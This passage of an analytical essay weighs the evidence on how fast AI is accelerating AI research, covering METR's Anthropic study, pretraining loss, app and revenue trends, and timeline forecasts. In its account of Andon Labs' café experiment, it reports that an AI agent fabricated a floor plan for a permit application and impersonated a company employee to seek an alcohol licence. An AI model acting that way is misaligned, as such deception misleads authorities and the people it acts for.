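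METR accepts that things other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but its 80% figure is about what kept the pace high a year later. METR also saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, so it could test nostalgebraist's explanation better than outsiders could. Still, the public has to take METR's judgment on trust, and the 80% figure deserves much less confidence than the rough doubling in pace.

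### What a doubling would mean for the researchers

If METR is right that the pace is twice the historical rate and that 20% of the increase comes from causes other than AI, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the historical rate. AI then multiplies that pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, get the same figure and warn that multiplying the overall pace by 1.7 is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

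Under Greenblatt's formula, staff would have to work about 3.7 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the 4x he considered very unlikely in April, though Anthropic's staff had better models by October. With METR's full range of 1.3x to 3x, and AI still given 80% of the credit, the formula gives anything from 1.7x to about 6x.

Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take an even higher labor speed-up, perhaps 10x. She assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so the labor speed-up has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. That gives 4x to 9x, which she raises because the easy ideas are gone after months of faster research and each new improvement takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x.

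The match between 10x and 12x is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's method squares a pace that has a wide error range. Small changes in the assumptions could have produced 4x or 20x. The best reason to take a large speed-up seriously is that Greenblatt's prediction for the pace of progress was too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. His model of how AI helps researchers was too pessimistic if AI's true contribution is near 1.7x, but it may not have been if the faster pace came mostly from reasoning training.

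### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in November 2026. A language model's first stage of training, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of

−log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this log-perplexity. It doesn't depend on what employees think of their own productivity, and a model can't reach the maximum score as it can on a benchmark.

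OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

That doesn't mean OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Loss has also dropped recently without a matching jump in capability scores. METR's tentative explanation,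 described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs.

The measurement may have problems too. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison. It also acknowledges that its set of test code is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

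Even if the drop in loss is entirely real, the graph doesn't show whether it came from a better training method devised by a person, one devised by an agent, or more chips. OpenAI's history suggests how the drop could have happened without help from AI. Its loss had barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

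On that account, the old trend is a poor baseline because it includes the stall, so "seven times as fast" partly reflects how badly pretraining had been going. Much of the research behind the first big drop would also date from 2024 and 2025, when agents were too weak to help much. AI could have contributed more to the models that followed, but measuring its share would require data on how much computing power each model used and where the improvements came from.

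## Which observations should move a forecast

Suppose you think a claim about coding agents is as likely to be true as false. There is a 90% chance that a surge in new software would be visible by now if the claim is true, and a 10% chance if it's false. These are the same illustrative numbers as in the example of Judge's flat charts. Seeing no surge has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 (10% divided by 90%), which lowers the probability of the claim from 50% to 10%.

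Now suppose software takes so long to appear that, even if the claim were true, there would be only a 30% chance of a visible surge by now. The ratio becomes 0.7/0.9, about 0.78, and the probability falls only to 44%. Two people who agree about every chart could still end up at 10% and 44% because they disagree about how likely a surge would be by now if the claim were true.

Since a surge did arrive in 2026, people now need to argue about the chance of a surge if the claim is false. If that chance is still 10%, the surge raises the claim's probability from 50% to 90%, or to 75% for someone who expected a long delay. But if the claim is that agents make experienced programmers much faster, millions of newcomers could produce a surge even if the claim is false. If the chance of that is 50%, the surge raises the claim's probability only to 64%, even for someone who expected no delay.

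The same agents and the same newcomers probably caused the rises in new apps, Steam games, packages and GitHub projects, so counting these as four independent observations would overstate the evidence. Four independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would combine to 81 and raise a 50% belief to 99%. One such observation would raise it to 75%, and the true figure is much closer to that.

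### What gives an observation weight

Seven questions help in estimating the two probabilities:

1. How close is the observation to the ability you care about?
2. How long does the ability take to show up in it?
3. How many human steps come in between?
4. What would have happened without AI?
5. Could somebody have gamed the result or picked the best cases?
6. Does the measure have room left to rise?
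7. Do the data cover current models?

Even among programming tasks, it can matter a lot how closely the observed tasks resemble the work being forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times as long on tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but only a third to a half as long on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of 320 hours on the easily checked tasks and five to eight hours on a company's ordinary work. The estimate for ordinary work is the most relevant to forecasting when AI can run a laboratory.

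A result can depend heavily on which cases were tested. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a test of research judgment at Anthropic. Claude Mythos suggested a better direction 64% of the time in cases where staff thought they had taken a wrong turn, but only 20% of the time where they thought they had chosen well. On its own, the first figure would make the model look like a better researcher than the staff, because it covers only cases the staff thought they had got wrong.

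The steps that humans still do often limit how far output can rise. If the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues fitted is right, releases could hardly rise any further however good agents became at writing code. For the same reason, a large rise can be more informative. A commenter on Kwa's post about Anthropic's eightfold rise in code pointed out that if other work takes half of everyone's time and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of it, even instant coding can only double the amount of code. For an eightfold rise, coding must have originally taken seven-eighths of the time. So either the other steps at Anthropic are much more flexible, or much of the new code needs less thought because it matters less.

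Data can also become outdated within months. In July, Wiblin thought that Anthropic's progress had jumped with Mythos and then returned to its old rate, though he warned that this rested on two data points two months apart. By November, METR had data on more models and estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump could still explain the public models' scores, but that this explanation is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included.

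It's hard to find an observation that does well on all seven questions. The observations most closely related to AI research come from inside AI companies, which can choose what to publish. App counts are much harder to manipulate, but they are only distantly related to AI research.

### Successes, failures and silence

One verified success shows that agents can do a task, but not how often they succeed. Carlini's compiler showed that a team of agents could write a large program in two weeks, but it would have shown the same thing even if nine other attempts had failed.

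Failures can limit how often agents succeed, provided that you know how many serious attempts there were. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the success rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

3/n

If an agent fails all 300 attempts at a task, its success rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. But outsiders usually see only the successes that somebody publishes. If people publish one success in ten, finding no published successes after 300 attempts only puts the rate below about 10%. If nobody tried the task, the lack of published successes isn't evidence about ability either way.

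The absence of published results is evidence against a capability only where many capable users tried to produce them and had a reason to publish. Famous mathematical problems meet both conditions, since anyone who solved one would announce it. But a company gains nothing by announcing tools it built for its own accountants.

Some of the best evidence on messier work comes from experiments in which people let agents try it. Wiblin describes two businesses that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put under AI management. One, a café in Stockholm, went from $18,000 in the bank to $2,000 in two months. The other, a shop in San Francisco, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months.

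The losses themselves are weak evidence, because most new cafés lose money. If 80% of competently run new businesses lose money in their first few months, compared with 99% of badly run ones, a loss has a likelihood ratio of 0.81 for competence, while a profit has a ratio of 20. With numbers like these, Wiblin is right to say that a profit would be a really big update for him.

The agents' individual decisions are more revealing than the accounts. The café's agent got an electricity supplier and hired two baristas. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated an Andon Labs employee to seek an alcohol license, and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. Interpreting mistakes like these doesn't require months of accounts. They are evidence against the claim that agents could run a business unsupervised in mid-2026, but they can't show how much better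 later models are.

### From time horizons to speed-ups

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group updates its forecasts every few months, so readers can see which evidence moved them. The table gives the median dates that two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecast for an automated coder.

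| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Time horizons |
| First quarter of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons that were growing faster than expected |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Speed-ups and revenue as well as time horizons |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the first change. One is that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered from three years to one his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Relying on this estimate is a weakness of the method, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs.

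Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that possibly no finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at AI companies. In their simplest model, the quantity that grows exponentially is the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of 1x means that AI is no help at all. If the speed-up is now *u*, its excess over one doubles every *d* months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of *U*, the wait in months is

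d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were 2x now, a doubling every five months and 20x for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Other inputs give quite different dates:

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Wait | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
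| 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The 1.2x is close to what METR measured for its returning developers, and the 4x is from Anthropic's staff survey. Switching between them moves the date by 20 months, whereas raising the target from 20x to 32x moves it by less than four. With this model, people mostly have to argue about the starting point instead of the target, which is an improvement because they can measure the starting point.

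The doubling time is harder to defend. Anthropic's survey results rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which is a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for other researchers who thought growth was slower.

Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration by staff doesn't matter much unless it has increased over time. That holds if staff always overstate the excess over 1x by the same factor. But if they always report 1.2 times the true speed-up, the true speed-ups would be 1.04x and 3.3x, and the excess would have doubled about every five weeks. If they report 1.5 times the true figure, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the earlier figure becomes a slowdown and no doubling time exists. The method is very sensitive to errors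 when the speed-up is close to 1x, and the early surveys were also the smallest.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, speed-ups and revenue all gave him similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results. Their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, so the new methods hadn't produced much agreement among them.

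The model makes a prediction that people can check soon. A starting speed-up of 2x in August 2026 leads to 5x by June 2027, while a starting speed-up of 1.2x leads to only 1.8x. Even a fairly crude measurement next summer could distinguish between these outcomes, if someone can find a way to include the people who refuse to work without AI.

### What revenue can show

The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Lifland and colleagues fit an exponential curve linking revenue to a general index of model capabilities, in which revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it first develops an automated coder, and estimate when its models would be good enough to earn that much.

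A simpler version uses time alone. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026. No theory establishes what revenue corresponds to an automated coder, but if we take $1 trillion a year as an illustrative figure, Anthropic would reach it 16 months after May if revenue grows tenfold each year, about 20 months if it grows sixfold, and 33 months if it grows threefold. If the figure is $300 billion instead, sixfold growth would take 12 months.

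Revenue is useful evidence because people rarely spend tens of billions of dollars on something they find useless, as Wiblin says, and because it has more room to rise than a benchmark score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario, while the speed-up to AI research was behind schedule. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. That average depends on how much weight each measure gets, and anyone mainly interested in automated research should probably give the speed-up more weight than revenue.

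Revenue can also grow for reasons other than better models. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in a year. Each dollar spent on serving customers thus brought in about twice as much revenue, which could reflect higher prices or cheaper computing. However, Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks revenue probably understates the value of AI, because competition from open-source models keeps prices down.

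The growth rate of total revenue can rise even when no company's growth rate does. Todd's figures for the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, show growth of 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualized 8x in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at 3–4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Suppose one company's revenue starts at $10 billion and grows 3.5x a year, while another's starts at $1 billion and grows 10x a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third.

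Short periods are even less reliable. Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did over five and a half months in early 2026, it would pass current world GDP in early 2028, which presumably won't happen.

### The November forecasts

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts again, this time by much more. All of the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. This milestone is more demanding than an automated coder. It requires AI so capable that a company would rather rely only on AI than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

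Their biggest single reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. They compared several ways of extrapolating from there:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (judging which research is worth doing) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
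| Extend self-reported speed-ups exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model in which AI speeds progress up 1.7x by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Four of the five methods point to 2027. But they rely on much the same information, most of it from Anthropic, so an error in Anthropic's data could shift several of the forecasts together.

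The February 2027 result also treats the 1.7x speed-up as a fact, because it keeps only the runs in which AI was speeding progress up by at least that much in November. METR gave a wide range for the overall pace and only guessed at AI's share. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. To raise the chance from 4% to more than 50%, METR's findings would have to be more than 24 times as probable with such a speed-up as without it. If they were six times as probable, the chance would rise only to 20%.

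The model might have been wrong, and Lifland and colleagues spend part of the update looking for reasons why. If the 4% was badly overconfident, a smaller ratio would be enough. Someone who starts at 15% and accepts a ratio of 6 ends up just above 50%.

Anthropic has also set itself a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra explains, its safety policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

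Writing a threshold in advance is useful because it makes the result harder to explain away afterwards. But Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and its incentives conflict. Investors may like a company that is speeding up, but crossing a safety threshold can bring new restrictions.

### Is the public evidence good enough?

Even the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report was inconclusive. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. He still considers the central finding significant.

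The most detailed criticism came from someone who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not in computing power for experiments. To see why this matters, Greenblatt's formula for overall progress can include experiments as well as labor:

⅔ × L^0.55 × C^0.45 + ⅓

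L is the speed-up of staff work, and C is computing power for experiments relative to its old trend. With L at 1 and C at 2, progress is 1.24 times as fast, which matches Tadepalli's figure. If Anthropic did have twice the usual computing power for experiments, doubling the overall pace would take a 3x staff speed-up instead of 5.3x.

Tadepalli considers it very likely that Anthropic has increased this computing power, because researchers who work faster can make good use of more experiments. This argument is sensible, but it partly undermines his conclusion. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused some of the resulting acceleration.

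He also thinks the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report, now about 12x, are implausible. By his calculation, even a 7x speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3x.

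This is a better question than "how much faster are you?" because people have to compare AI with something whose value they know. But the OpenAI researchers were comparing frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 had already made them 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup would be nearly 2x. They also work for a different company with different models. So their answers are good evidence against 12x as a typical figure, but they don't show that the total speedup is as small as 1.3x.

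Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models caught up on benchmarks in late 2026. If in-house AI were the main driver of progress, a company with weaker models should have fallen further behind. The observation is fair, but DeepMind may still have weaker unreleased models, and a company can catch up by fixing earlier mistakes.

METR's study is about AI research, so even if its findings are right, they support the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher much better than the forecast of AI that beats experts at everything. Tadepalli notes that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI could automate AI research. They doubt that this would quickly lead to AI that is good at everything else, because the necessary data are hard to collect. METR's findings have little bearing on that disagreement.

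Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks many are correcting for having ignored what the companies had been saying for months. Someone who already believed those companies should have expected METR's result and changed their forecast only slightly when it arrived.

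Tadepalli is suspicious because the revisions were so one-sided. You can check whether a revision makes sense, because your belief before an observation has to equal the average of the beliefs you might hold after it, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose you gave a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 30% chance, and thought there was a one in four chance that METR would find a doubling. If that finding takes you to 60%, then any other finding should have taken you, on average, down to 20%. A forecaster who wouldn't have moved towards later dates if METR had found no doubling wasn't justified in moving so far towards earlier ones.

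### A panel that expects a much longer wait

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The panel considered AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

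The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expected year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Multiplying the 25% by the 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, lower than the AI Futures Project's range for a similar milestone before 2028.

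The definitions don't explain much of this gap. The panel's definition requires AI to be commercially available and affordable, which could add some delay, but it only requires AI to beat good professionals, while the AI Futures Project's definition requires it to beat the best. The project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The panel's answers about time horizons suggest that its members expected progress to slow sharply, which fits their distant dates for general AI. When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. The median forecast for 2030 was eight hours, which implies a doubling roughly every three years after 2026. Wiblin puts the recent doubling time at about four months. These growth rates are crude estimates because they combine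 medians from separate questions.

The slowdown hasn't happened so far. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put the 80% horizon of a preview version of Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to what the experts expected by December. By September, Naam's extrapolation put the leading models at more than 26 hours. The panel answered before most of 2026's evidence was available, so its numbers are best read as what informed people thought that spring.

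Forecasters' recent record is a reason for caution. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

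But 18 months of fast progress is in some ways a single test. Whoever had predicted the fastest progress was bound to look accurate, even if they always predict it. The AI Futures Project has missed in both directions, since its 2025 scenario ran ahead of events and its August model underestimated how fast they were moving. Neither group's record justifies adopting its dates unchanged, and the panel's record would be more useful if the panel answered the same questions again now.

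### How much each observation should count

The table applies the seven questions to the main kinds of evidence. "Informative" here means likely to change the probability of the claim in the second column.

| Observation | Claim it tests | When it is informative | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App counts | AI lets people make more software | A rise counts for the claim, and no rise by late 2026 would have counted heavily against it | Short delay, few human steps, hard to game | Can't separate newcomers from faster programmers, and far from AI research |
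| Use and payment | Agents make things people value | Lasting use counts strongly for it, while low use counts weakly against it | Real customers make the choice | Slow discovery, crowded markets and hidden private tools |
| Releases | Developers finish more software | A large rise counts for it, but a small one says little about coding ability | Comparisons with tools that don't use AI | Human steps leave little room to rise |
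| Unaided projects | Agents can finish work alone | One checked success shows that it is possible, while failures count only after many serious attempts | Very close to the ability | People publish the best cases and may understate their own help |
| Verified proofs | Models can do hard intellectual work when a computer can check it | A success counts strongly for it, and one unsolved problem says little | Recent, almost impossible to fake, and no customers needed | Says little about work that needs human judgment |
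| Randomized trials | AI makes developers faster | Both ways, for the people and tools in the trial | A built-in comparison | Keen users avoid working without AI, and results date quickly |
| Staff surveys | AI makes staff at AI companies faster | A low figure is more informative than a high one, because most known biases push the figure up | Recent, and can cover unreleased models | Exaggeration, vague questions and selective publication |
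| Laboratory progress | AI speeds up AI research | Both ways, but a faster pace counts only as far as other causes can be ruled out | Closest to what forecasters want to know | Redactions, extra computing power and benchmarks that are nearly full |
| Revenue | Customers find AI worth paying for | Sustained growth counts for it, and a long stall would count against it | Plenty of room to rise, and buyers risk their own money | Prices, margins and the mix of companies also affect it |
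| National productivity | AI saves labor across the whole economy | Ordinary growth counts against very large savings, but not against modest ones | Hard for any AI company to game | Long delays, many other causes and a great distance from any one model |
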